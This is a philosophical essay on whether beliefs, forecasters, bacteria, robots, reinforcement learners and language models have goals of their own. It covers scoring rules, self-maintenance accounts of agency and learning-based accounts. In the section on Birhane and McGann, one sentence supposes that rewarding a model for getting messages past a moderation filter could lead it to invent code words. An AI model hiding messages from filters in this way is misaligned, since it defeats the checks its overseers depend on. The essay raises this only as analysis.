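Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, thinks earlier instrumentalists were wrong to look for a single goal that everyone shares, or a single way in which good beliefs are always useful. He compares believing well with being healthy. Few people pursue health for its own sake, but it helps with a career, a marriage or dancing. Willoughby calls health an embedded goal, meaning one whose achievement promotes many other goals. A person can have an embedded goal without knowing it. A child playing chess for the first time has the embedded goal of castling early, even if he doesn't know castling exists, because it would help him win.

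The goal of believing in line with the evidence is embedded in the same way, but more deeply, because it helps with finding food, planning ahead and being worth listening to. Even a dull fact always has some chance of mattering later. Because so many other goals support this one, it survives when any one of them changes. Willoughby thinks this explains why epistemic reasons seem so much steadier than a reason to go for a walk.

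Willoughby uses this to answer a version of Kelly's film example. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series, and a colleague who assumes he watched it shouts that a character has died. Max wishes he didn't know. But he also wants to get on with his colleagues, and refusing to believe what one of them just told him would not help. Philosophers can block this answer by supposing that Max's only goal in life is to believe that the character survived. In that case, Willoughby accepts that Max has no epistemic reasons at all. He suggests that we feel otherwise because "follow the evidence" is such a reliable rule of thumb that we apply it even to imaginary people for whom it has no point.

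Willoughby is probably right that intuitions about a person with one goal are poor evidence. He also fairly challenges his opponents: if the authority of evidence doesn't depend on usefulness, it is a suspicious coincidence that people learned to respect evidence because doing so was useful. His theory works less well for ordinary people and trivial facts. The evidence that Russell was left-handed could be overwhelming, while the chance that Kelly will ever need to know is tiny. That tiny expected benefit may explain why Kelly has some reason to believe it, but not why the reason is so strong.

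### Beliefs, basketball shots and forecasts

Worsnip thinks that a claim well supported by evidence merits belief regardless of your goals, just as a growling tiger a few feet away merits fear. If tigers can smell fear, being afraid may get you killed, but the tiger still merits fear. He adds that instrumentalists have to assume that goals give us reasons, which is no easier to explain than the claim that evidence does. They also have to rely on facts about what the evidence supports, and they don't claim that those facts depend on goals.

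Carter argues the opposite in *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals*. As Worsnip describes his view, a belief is like a basketball shot. Anyone who believes something aims at truth, so a belief is successful if it is true and competent if the believer formed it reliably. A shot can be excellent as a shot even when the player should have passed, and a belief can likewise be excellent as a belief even if nobody had any reason to hold it. Worsnip replies that a claim can merit belief, whereas a basketball doesn't merit being thrown well.

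*Epistemic normativity as autotelic* (2025) distinguishes between judging an activity by how well it brings about some further goal and judging it by a standard contained in the idea of the activity itself. Forecasting might have a standard of the second kind. We would hardly call something a forecast unless it was supposed to match what happens, which is why the parking ticket doesn't count as one.

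The forecaster's output looks more like a shot than a belief. For Worsnip, a belief is an attitude that someone can adopt for a reason, as fear and hope are, whereas the river program just turns gauge readings into a number. If he is right, step 1 is false for believers, but the forecaster may still have no reasons. On his view, if a passive system had beliefs, they would have to fit the evidence even if the system had no goals. Hannon and Woodard would explain the same demand by the goals of a community, which need not be the believer's own. Neither account requires a system to have its own goals in order to be right or wrong.

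Worsnip also discusses a version of instrumentalism that he considers perhaps the best, on which someone's epistemic reasons are the reasons for belief they would have if they wanted the truth. He objects that we could equally well define "counter-epistemic" reasons, which people would have if they wanted to believe falsehoods, and we would then need to explain why epistemic reasons matter more. This is a serious problem in the case of people, but the forecaster's standard does depend on which goal was chosen. Engineers could have trained the same program to print numbers as far from the true level as possible, and an accurate forecast would then have counted as an error in training.

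### One set of data and three best forecasts

A belief can be true and well supported without being worth having. *Epistemic Normativity* (Grimm, 2009) examines the popular idea that a belief counts as good when it promotes whatever has value from the standpoint of knowledge. Berker's handout sets out a dilemma for this idea. If only truths that interest us have value, we have no grounds for criticising someone who glances at a dusty desk and decides that it has eighteen specks on it. But if all truths have value, so does the truth about the specks, which is hard to believe. We can avoid this dilemma by saying that the evidence for "eighteen" is poor whatever anyone cares about, while the importance of getting the number right depends on what people want.

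Mistakes in prediction can be separated in the same way. Suppose that, given the upstream readings, tomorrow's water level at the bridge is equally likely to be any of ten levels, numbered 1 to 10, and the program has to print one number. The best number depends on how the engineers score the program's errors.

Squared error, a common rule, multiplies each miss by itself, so a miss of 4 counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 1. The best forecast is then the average of the ten levels, 5.5. Under absolute error, a miss of 4 counts only four times as much as a miss of 1, and any forecast from 5 to 6 is equally good. Raising the forecast within that range moves it away from the five lower levels and towards the five higher ones by the same amount, so the total error stays the same.

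But the people by the river may not mind the two kinds of miss equally. If the forecast is too high, they carry some sandbags for nothing. If it is too low, their cellars flood. Suppose each level of guessing too low costs nine times as much as each level of guessing too high. Between 8 and 9, raising the forecast by one level adds a cost of 1 for each of the eight levels below it and saves 9 for each of the two above, so it is worth raising. Between 9 and 10, there are nine levels below and one above, and the costs balance. Any forecast from 9 to 10 is therefore best. The average costs are as follows:

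| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Too low costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| 5.5 | 8.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 20.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 28.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The river, the data and the chances are the same in every column, and only the purpose differs. The best forecast can even be an impossible value. If the river can only stand at one of the ten whole levels, 5.5 is certain to be wrong, but it is still the best forecast under squared error.

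Someone who thinks that accuracy needs no goal could object that the example forces the program to reduce ten possibilities to one number. If it printed the probability of each level instead, the town could decide for itself about sandbags. This is a good objection because, under several widely used scoring rules, the best probabilities to print are the true ones. Changing the program's purpose from scoring well under one of these rules to scoring well under another would therefore not change the ideal forecast.

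The choice of scoring rule would affect how we rank imperfect forecasts. Suppose a river floods on one night in ten, and forecasters can't tell which. One forecaster gives a flood no chance every night, and another always says 50 per cent. If we square the gap between the stated probability and what happened (counting a flood as 1 and a dry night as 0), their average penalties are 0.1 and 0.25, so the forecaster who rules out floods does better. A logarithmic rule penalises a forecaster more heavily the less probability it gave to what happened, and the penalty is infinite if it gave none, so the forecaster who says 50 per cent does far better. Under both rules, the ideal forecast is 10 per cent. But real forecasters are never ideal, so somebody has to decide how bad it is to call a flood impossible.

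Engineers who train a predictor choose what it should predict, from which data, and how heavily to penalize each kind of error. In the first stage of training a language model, the model predicts text and the penalty is usually logarithmic. If a newspaper in the training data reported that a river reached level 6 when it reached 9, a model that predicts "6" scores better than one that predicts "9". The "6" is correct as a prediction of the newspaper's text, but wrong if someone reads it as a claim about the river. Which standard applies depends on what people want the model for.

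A trained predictor has a standard to meet, but one chosen by its designers. Whether training can make that standard the system's own is a separate question. Sutton is partly right that without a goal there is no right thing to say, because only a purpose can settle whether the forecaster should print 5.5 or 9. But the river will reach some level tomorrow, and the readings make some levels more likely than others, regardless of anyone's goals. A hydrologist who minimises squared error and a town that fears floods could print different numbers from the same ten probabilities while agreeing completely about the river.

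## The view that only a self-maintaining system has goals of its own

Many theorists of biology and cognition think a system's own goals come from its need to maintain itself, and some think this is the only possible source. A bacterium, for example, falls apart if it stops taking in food and replacing its own parts. Nobody chose what counts as going well for it, whereas the forecaster's engineers could change what counted as a good forecast by changing a scoring rule.

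The fullest statement of the view is Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009). They thought that roboticists used the word "agent" too loosely, and that the usual definitions relied on words that themselves needed defining, such as "action" and "goal". They start from the broad description of an agent that Barandiaran and Almendros later took up, and derive three conditions from it.

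### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

The condition of individuality requires an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A pen, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock hold together physically, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on someone who wants to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually treat robots as units for similar reasons.

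Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. This is hard to make precise, so the definition requires only that the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. The system doesn't have to supply the energy, since a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and gliding is still something it does. Nor does the definition rely on statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes around it, because someone diving off a cliff moves almost exactly like someone falling off it, except for a split second at the start.

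In symbols, let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions under which they interact:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The equations for S and E treat the system and its environment alike, since each changes in a way that depends on both. The equation for p breaks this symmetry because, for a limited time T, the state of the system changes some of the conditions in Q. A diver on a cliff edge is interacting with solid ground until a few muscle movements put her into free fall. In the middle of a field, the same movements would only carry her forward a little, because she doesn't control all the conditions in Q.

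The paper admits that whoever builds the model often has to choose what counts as a condition and what counts as another variable. For example, if we treat whether the pump is on as a condition on how the cellar water behaves, the pump controller changes that condition and seems to pass. But if we treat it as another variable, the controller and the water just affect each other.

Normativity requires the system to regulate its interactions by a norm that comes from the system itself, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet cannot fail to obey gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't answer to any norm of hers, so they aren't actions. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

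| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the interaction? | Interaction meets its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

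Only the bacterium is acting. These judgments apply to particular interactions, so the person with tremors is still an agent when she picks up a cup.

The definition describes a system that could meet all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, helps at least one other to continue, and would tend to run down on its own. The network also depends on its environment, and it changes how it interacts with that environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going.

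The pump controller fails this test at the start because its parts do not depend on the system to persist. Its float, relay and motor work together to keep the cellar dry, but the float would remain intact if it were removed and left on a shelf. The definition also excludes the reinforcement learning programs that Sutton favours, however much they learn from acting, if their only standard is a reward that designers have fixed. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that neither optimising a function fixed from outside nor a bare action loop is enough for agency.

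### Who marks off the observer?

The argument for making individuality a condition of agency comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote about biological identity in 1968. A clock is the same clock after a repair because people remember it and keep treating it as the same, so its identity depends on theirs. If those people also needed an observer to distinguish them as individuals, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Jonas concluded that some things must have an identity that doesn't depend on an observer, and he thought living organisms were such things.

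This is a good argument that some agents don't owe their identity to an observer, but it leaves open whether others do. If the householder distinguishes herself from her surroundings by living, the regress stops with her. She can then distinguish the pump controller from its surroundings, much as the town council could supply the forecaster's standard.

To exclude the controller, a defender needs a further premise, that a thing with a borrowed identity cannot have norms of its own. This is plausible for the controller, since what it ought to do changed when the householder decided she wanted a cistern. (Some critics go further and say that all three conditions depend on an observer's choices, even for organisms.)

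### A bacterium climbing a sugar gradient

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions in order to a bacterium. Because it keeps making its own parts and membrane, it continually separates itself from the water around it. This gives it norms by which sugar is good for it and a compound that breaks down the membrane is bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. Finally, it changes its own interactions with the water by swimming towards more sugar and absorbing it.

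A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims fairly straight when it turns its flagella one way, and tumbles and sets off in a new direction when it turns them the other way. It tumbles less often if the concentration of sugar has been rising over the last few seconds. On average this takes it up the gradient, although it has only the changing concentration to guide it and, as Barandiaran and colleagues point out, no access to its own movement through space.

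Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that making and maintaining itself is not enough to give a system goals of its own. A cell either keeps producing itself or dies, and this alone doesn't make some living states better or worse for it than others. For things to go badly for a living cell, it must be able to detect that it is nearing the limit of what it can survive and act to turn back. Di Paolo called this ability adaptivity. In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, he says an adaptive act begins when the organism senses the bad tendency and ends when it has reversed the tendency and the response switches off. A bacterium fits this description well when it tumbles as sugar becomes scarcer, finds a better direction and settles into a longer run.

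However, in 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Receptors on its surface respond to the molecule and send a signal to the flagella, whether or not the metabolism is getting anything from it. This is a difficulty for the view, because it makes the bacterium look much like the float switch in the cellar. Some bacteria, like the one in the table, do swim in a way that depends on their metabolism, but the best-known case of bacterial navigation largely doesn't.

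A defender can reply that swimming towards sugar usually feeds the metabolism that builds the bacterium's receptors, whereas pumping out a cellar never builds a float switch. This satisfies the wording of the definition, but a footnote adds that regulation must involve the system as a whole, and that a part following a fixed norm regardless of the system's state is an external constraint on the system. On this stricter reading, the bacterium, the standard example of an agent, may not be acting when it swims. Reflexes raise the same problem, and the paper lists them among its open questions.

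### Habits that keep themselves going

A bacterium needs only to survive, but people also care about things like chess and gardens. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for these broader concerns by leaving open what kinds of processes make up the network. These processes might be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or habits. On their definition, being alive is enough for agency, at least when staying alive requires some regulation, but it isn't necessary.

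A habit can maintain itself in roughly the way a metabolism does. Suppose a woman cycles to work. Cycling keeps her fit, so the hill stays manageable, and because she rides every day she keeps the bicycle in repair and has no reason to buy a bus pass. If she stops for a winter, all of this starts to fall away, and the habit may not survive. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a person is a mesh of such habits, and that acting on them keeps up an identity with norms of its own. Their example is themselves: they think of themselves as philosophers, want to write something good about language models, and so struggle to get a sentence right. (Supporters of active inference, a theory on which organisms act so as to bring about what they predict, can describe this in similar terms, with beliefs in place of habits.)

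Researchers have also applied the definition to a simple simulated robot whose sensors and motors are connected to a medium that changes with use. When the robot passes through a combination of sensor readings and motor activity, the medium records how that combination was changing. If the robot comes near the same combination again, the record pushes it to do what it did before. Records fade unless the robot revisits them, so a pattern of behaviour lasts only if it keeps leading the robot back to where the pattern began. The researchers concluded that some of these patterns count as individuals under the definition, and that they can adjust to changes in the environment in ways that help them last.

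The simulation shows how something could satisfy the definition without any chemistry, which raises a difficulty for the view. If nothing can really go well or badly for a pattern in a simulated robot, then meeting the conditions is not enough to have a goal of one's own. Otherwise, running a program has produced a very simple agent, and step 4 of the original argument needs an exception.

### The verdict on language models

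Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models and find that the models fail on individuality and normativity and partly fail on asymmetry. A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself; people do that. It is even hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through, the stored operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which would run some other program just as readily.

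As for normativity, engineers define the error that training reduces, and giving a bad answer doesn't damage the model. A company may retire a model that performs badly, but that is the company's decision. The authors also argue that a model lacks norms because it can often find a mistake in its own answer when asked, but doesn't notice it otherwise. This second observation is out of date, since models trained to reason at length now often stop and correct themselves unprompted. The authors could still say that the standard isn't the model's, because people wrote the purposeful text it learned from and chose what to reward. Better self-correction wouldn't answer that objection, because it wouldn't change where the standard came from.

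Whether a model meets the asymmetry condition is less clear. It does nothing until it receives a prompt, and its response depends on the prompt, its fixed parameters and some randomness. But its output feeds back into its input, so it partly shapes what it does next, and more so when developers connect it to tools. The paper does not consider this enough to make the model an agent without the other two conditions, and calls it an automaton and a "library-that-talks".

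If a language model can meet the definition, it is most likely through habits. Practice during use can't strengthen a habit in the model's parameters, but a pattern can persist in the text. When a model has begun to repeat a phrase, for example, each repetition tends to make another more likely. The repetition keeps itself going, but it fails Di Paolo's standard for the same reason a whirlpool does, because nothing in it responds when something is about to break it.

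### Why Jaeger thinks that no algorithm acts

Jaeger agrees that organisms have goals because they make themselves, but he goes further than the 2009 definition requires by also arguing from how engineers build computers. Engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its genes encode the enzymes that read them. An enzyme works only after it has folded into the right shape, and folding requires a chemical environment that the whole cell maintains and no gene specifies.

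An algorithm in a robot, by contrast, needs people to supply its sensors, its motors and the rules for interpreting them. It also spends no energy on staying in existence, since someone can store it, erase it and reload it without loss. Some bacteria come fairly close to this, because they can form spores that lie dormant for years. Jaeger acknowledges that programs can imitate self-production. Since John von Neumann's work on automata, published in 1966, researchers have had patterns that copy themselves on a grid of cells following fixed rules. Jaeger replies that such a simulation remains cut off from the physical world and captures only part of what an organism can do.

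These differences between organisms and computers are real, but they don't quite establish that a robot can't act. A cell can swim even though its genome can't. Similarly, a supporter of robot agency needn't claim that the algorithm acts, only that the physical robot does, with its battery, motors and running program. Jaeger can reply, correctly, that the robot doesn't make its own parts. But neither does a clockwork robot with no software, so that objection is about self-maintenance and not specifically about algorithms.

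Jaeger also says that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, because it works on behalf of the people who made it. But border collies got their drive to herd sheep from breeders, who wanted dogs that were useful to shepherds, and a collie still seems to want to herd. So a goal can belong to an animal even if other agents put it there for their own purposes. On Jaeger's view, the difference between the collie and the robot must then be that the collie keeps itself alive.

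### What is at stake in a conversation

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) draw the narrower conclusion that present language models are not linguistic agents in the way that people are. They work in the enactive tradition, which treats thinking as something living bodies do as they deal with the world. They see language as a way of acting with other people, which a collection of text records only in part.

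They name three things that language models lack. One is embodiment. When two people misunderstand each other, they can draw on experience they share because their bodies are similar. Another is participation. Listeners help speakers who stumble, and a study the authors cite found a request for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation. The authors had seen little of this from chatbots, but developers can train a chatbot to ask questions, so that contrast may not last.

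Finally, Birhane and McGann argue that language models lack precariousness, which connects their argument to self-maintenance. People can lose a friendship or a job when a conversation goes wrong, while a chatbot risks nothing by answering. Their main example is "algospeak", the code words that people invent to get past automatic moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead" and "leg booty" for "LGBT". People invented these words because they badly needed to discuss subjects that the filters blocked, and their communities understood what they meant. Birhane and McGann accept that a model might swap words if prompted, but they doubt that it would start doing so by itself, since it has nothing it needs to say.

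The example shows how much people can have at stake in talking, but it is less clear that these stakes have to rest on self-maintenance. Someone who gets round a filter to talk about a dead friend is usually not protecting her own survival. The authors can reply that friendships and conversations are also precarious and that people have to keep them up, which extends the idea of self-maintenance much as habits do. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for getting messages past a filter might well produce code words too, though the authors could answer that the pressure would then come from the trainers. They do not count fluent text as evidence of linguistic agency, but leave open that engineers might one day build an artificial linguistic agent.

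### Bees, salmon and smokers

Many organisms do things that shorten their lives. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die. Some people smoke or go on hunger strike. The goals behind such actions are hard to explain if a creature's goals come from its need to maintain itself.

Jaeger answers that most self-sacrifice in nature benefits offspring or other relatives. This explains why stinging evolved, but it changes the theory, because the bee's goal now comes from what natural selection favoured in its ancestors rather than from its own need to stay alive. He treats suicide as a tragic exception and says that overcoming the instinct to survive takes a person considerable effort. Even if it does, someone who overcomes an instinct in order to do something else seems to have a goal that didn't come from the instinct.

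Appealing to habits is a better way to answer the objection about smoking. Under the definition, an action only has to help maintain some of the processes that make up the agent, and each cigarette helps maintain the habit of smoking. But the smoker then has conflicting norms. If she quits, she fails by the standard of the habit and succeeds by the standard of her lungs, and the definition doesn't determine which standard is hers. A hunger striker who dies is a harder case, because starving herself ends all the processes that make her up, including her habits.

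Defenders would do better to say that an agent's actions generally, but not always, help to maintain it. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a poison that happens to fit its sugar receptors. If every action had to help maintain the agent, this swim would not count as an action, and so could not be a failed one, even though normativity was supposed to allow for failure.

### Whether survival is the only source of norms

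A fire heats and dries the wood next to it, which helps it keep burning. Yet few people would say that things have gone badly for a fire when somebody puts it out. So self-maintenance alone cannot be enough for having a norm, and defenders of the view have to explain what a bacterium has that a fire lacks.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, grants a rudimentary kind of self to patterns that help to maintain themselves, such as tornadoes and the rolling currents that form in a liquid heated from below. But a tornado can do nothing to preserve itself when the weather changes. It also has no division of labour, since all its molecules contribute to the pattern in much the same way. By contrast, even a protocell, a simple precursor of living cells, has a part that can do its job badly. Its membrane fails if it lets food in so fast that the cell bursts, or so slowly that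 the reactions inside run down.

This clearly distinguishes a protocell from a tornado, but it only establishes what the membrane must do if the protocell is to last. Finlay's formula would likewise imply that the fire ought to reach the dry log in order to keep burning. That leaves open why lasting should count as the protocell's own goal. Jonas's answer was that a living thing exists only by continually doing what keeps it in existence, so existing is already its goal. Division of labour and self-regulation make that easier to believe but don't prove it, and someone who sees no goal in the fire could reasonably ask for more.

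Even if we accept Jonas's answer, we would need another argument to show that norms have no other source. A woman making a will may want her children to have the house after she dies, when there will be nothing of hers left to maintain. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that her plans ultimately depend on preserving her identity, perhaps as a good mother. That could explain how she came to have the goal, but she still wants the children to have the house. Self-maintenance may make her capable of having goals without determining what they are about.

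That weaker claim would be enough to exclude the pump controller and the forecaster. But defending it still requires a reason to think that nothing else, such as a history of natural selection or training, could make a system capable of having goals. Barandiaran and colleagues give examples of self-maintaining agents and argue that an observer's judgment cannot supply an agent's norms. Neither point rules out selection or training.

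### A robot that could come to harm

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers should make robots vulnerable, using soft materials that are easy to damage and full of sensors, so that a robot can monitor its own condition. Engineers usually make a robot tougher so that it can ignore its surroundings. The vulnerable robot would learn how outside events affect its internal state, and act to keep that state within safe limits, as an animal does with its temperature or blood sugar. Man and Damasio thought such a machine might have something comparable to feelings.

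Imagine one of these robots in the cellar in place of the pump controller. Its skin rots in standing water, so it pumps the water out, and it patches itself and recharges when it needs to. If the householder decides that she wants a cistern after all, standing water is still just as bad for the robot, as chocolate is for Walsh's dog. (The householder may prefer the float switch for exactly that reason.)

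Barandiaran notes that robots need people to design them and keep them in existence, so he doesn't take them as a starting point for understanding agency. This dependence alone is a weak reason to deny that robots can be agents, because a newborn kitten needs its mother, and the 2009 definition allows an agent's origins and development to depend on others. A stronger reason is that the robot in the cellar maintains parts it didn't make. If its battery ran flat, most of it would stay unchanged until somebody recharged it, whereas a kitten that starved to death could not be revived. The robot's designers also decided which states it should treat as safe, though evolution did something similar for the kitten.

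Jaeger sets a very high standard for how much of itself a robot would have to make. Its program would have to generate its own hardware to suit its own goals, which would take a new kind of computer and materials much more adaptable than any now available. He thinks such a system is more likely to come out of a biology laboratory. This is mainly a forecast about engineering. Barandiaran and colleagues are more open to the possibility of an artificial agent, and regard their definition as a guide to what people would have to build. The definition requires processes that keep one another going and would run down alone. A soft robot might achieve this for its skin long before it could for its processor.

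Man and Damasio also expected that a robot that looked after itself would function well in a wider range of environments. Engineers could test this claim about performance by putting a soft robot and a float switch in neighbouring cellars for a winter and comparing how dry the cellars stayed.

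## The view that training or design can give a system its goals

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that behaviour becomes action through learning. His conditions don't require the learner to keep itself alive, so they offer a possible source of goals other than self-maintenance. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), he counted a movement as an action when a thought governs it, and he explained this governing by how the link between thought and movement arose. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, restates the account as three conditions:

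1. An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at things as it explores, and the red pellets taste good. A state of its visual system that occurs when red pellets are in view will come to trigger pecking. If that state had instead occurred when gravel was in view, the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it. So what the state indicates helps explain why the bird pecks, and Dretske was willing to call the state a belief that there are red pellets ahead.

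A thermostat also has an internal state that goes with cold and turns on the heating. But the maker wired the two together, and the thermostat learned nothing. The same is true of the float switch in the cellar. The scarlet gilia, a plant, also learned nothing, though its flowers change colour at the height of summer and it must have some internal state that tracks the season.

Daniel Dennett asked why the link has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could also install it because of what the state indicates. Butlin answers that thermostats and plants would then be agents, but he admits that this answer is unsatisfying. He adds that an agent should perhaps have some independence from what its designer knew, and he accepts Dretske's learning requirement without claiming to have proved it. The requirement excludes some behaviour that looks like action. A cuckoo chick, still blind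 and about a day old, heaves the other eggs out of the nest. It has had no chance to learn this, so on Dretske's view it isn't acting.

Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. His own conditions don't support this, since engineers can build a machine that then learns.

### Functions from a history of selection

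Ruth Millikan's 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* offers a source of norms that also covers inborn behaviour. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why such things exist now. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function. Thudding isn't, although every heart does it. A thing can also have a function it fails to perform. Nearly all sperm fail to fertilise an egg, but fertilising is still their function because the few that succeeded explain why sperm exist now.

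A chameleon may turn a shade that no chameleon has turned before. On Millikan's account, that shade still has the function of matching the background, because that is what the colour-changing mechanism is for. Learned behaviour can get a function in a similar way, even if none of the animal's ancestors behaved like that.

Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. Christopher Boorse gives the example of a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who counts both natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of function. Both processes build complex systems that can reach the same result in varied conditions.

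In the best-known objection to such theories, the subject of *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to form Swampman, a creature physically identical to a normal human. Swampman has no history, so by these theories his thoughts aren't about anything. Butlin similarly accepts that Swampman would not be an agent straight away. This is hard to believe, because Swampman would walk to the fridge and open it just as you would.

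Even if selection and learning can both create norms without anyone deciding on them, we still need to know when a whole system has a goal, because a heart has a function without being an agent.

### How a pump controller could learn to start early

Butlin looks for the answer in reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a loop. It receives the state of its environment, produces an action, and then receives the new state and a number called the reward. It changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to get more reward in total. Sutton said in an interview on AIhub that reward is the modern way to formulate a goal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the idea that every goal amounts to maximising a reward one of the field's dogmas.

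Suppose an engineer replaces the float switch with a learning program. On some evenings, the river is rising and the sump is full, and the program can either pump or wait. If it pumps, it loses 1 point for the electricity. The water arrives an hour later, when the program has no more decisions to make. If the sump is empty by then, the floor stays dry and the program loses no more points. If the sump is full, the floor floods and the program loses 10 points.

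The program knows none of this. It keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow each choice and each situation, and every estimate starts at zero. A common method called Q-learning corrects the estimates by this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s, a) is the old estimate for taking action a in state s. Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action in the new state. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less, but here we can set it to 1. After each step, the program moves the old estimate by some fraction of the error, say half.

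| Night | What happens | Estimate for waiting | Estimate for pumping | Estimate for a full sump when water arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits, floor floods | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | Waits, floor floods | −2.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 3 | Pumps, floor stays dry | −2.5 | −0.5 | −7.5 |

On the first night, the flood lowers only the estimate for having a full sump. On the second, waiting leads to a full sump, already rated at −5, and half of that passes back to the estimate for waiting, which falls to −2.5. By the third night pumping has the higher estimate, so the program pumps then and every time afterwards, and the estimate for pumping settles towards −1. The estimate for waiting stays at −2.5, although the true figure is −10, because the program no longer waits and the estimate is no longer updated. The program still ranks pumping above waiting, which is enough to keep the cellar dry.

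### Outputs chosen for what they lead to

The program pumps even though pumping brings an immediate loss. For Butlin, this distinguishes an agent from a system that merely meets Dretske's conditions, such as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by the same kind of correction as a language model's first training, with labels in place of next words. A pattern of activity that occurred with pictures of pandas came to cause the output "panda" because it occurred with those pictures. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but its outputs had no effect on which picture came next, and Butlin thinks it pursues no goal.

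He therefore requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs lead to later inputs must influence the learning, which must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best usually fails this test, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A program that plans with a complete map supplied by its programmer also fails, because it hasn't learned anything.

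Some learning programs build a map of what each action leads to and search ahead in it. Butlin counts these as agents, along with programs like the one in the cellar, which has no map and only passes credit backwards. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter and requires an agent to be able to model the outcomes of its possible actions. The cellar program would probably not qualify, because its numbers record how well pumping turned out but not that it left the floor dry. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), by contrast, argues that even programs without a map can have intentions.

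Suppose the engineer records the trained program's choices and trains a second program to copy them, as AlexNet copied labels. Both programs pump on the same evenings. Butlin says only the first is an agent, because the consequences of pumping shaped its learning. The second learned from examples, and the consequences explain only where those examples came from. He also says the first program would still be an agent if the engineer stopped it from learning any further.

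If the pump wears out, however, the frozen original will fail exactly as the copy does. Butlin's distinction may be right about what agency is, but it won't help the householder predict which program will cope. She needs to know whether the program is still learning. Abel and colleagues similarly complain that their field treats learning as finding the solution to a task when it should treat it as adaptation.

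### Degrees of agency and tests of commitment

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung rates systems on five scales, because he thinks a single line between agents and everything else leaves out too much. Goal-directedness is how far a system steers towards certain states. Following Dennett, he judges this by whether describing the system as having goals helps us predict what it does. Autonomy is how far it starts its own activity and relies on what it has learned. Efficacy is how far it changes the world without help. The other two scales are planning ahead and acting for reasons. A system with no goal-directedness also scores zero on the other four scales.

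The learning program in the cellar does fairly well on the first three scales and shows a little planning. Dung's scales apply whether a goal comes from evolution, design or somewhere else. He defends this neutrality partly on practical grounds, since a theory that excluded artificial agents in advance could not describe how AI systems differ in agency. That is a good reason to want the scales, but it won't persuade Jaeger, who thinks there are no artificial agents to describe. Dung allows that research might show that a goal's origin does matter.

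Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that programs that use a model to search ahead can act for reasons. As Dung reports the argument, such a program represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on them. Dung replies that this is only a more advanced kind of goal-directedness. He suggests that acting for reasons requires beliefs, and perhaps also the ability to reflect on one's reasons and reject them. By that standard, many animals have goals but do not act for reasons, so a defender of trained goals does not need to show that trained systems act for reasons.

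Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, asks the more demanding question of when we could hold an AI system responsible. He proposes a behavioural test for whether a system is committed to a goal. The tester changes the system's limits, such as its memory, time or information, and sees whether it changes its strategy to do as well as it can within the new limits. Commitment comes in degrees. For example, one vegan eats meat when a restaurant has nothing else, while another would do so only when starving on a desert island. Fleig-Goldstein calls one system more committed than another only if everything that would defeat the first system's commitment would also defeat the second's, and something else would defeat only the second's.

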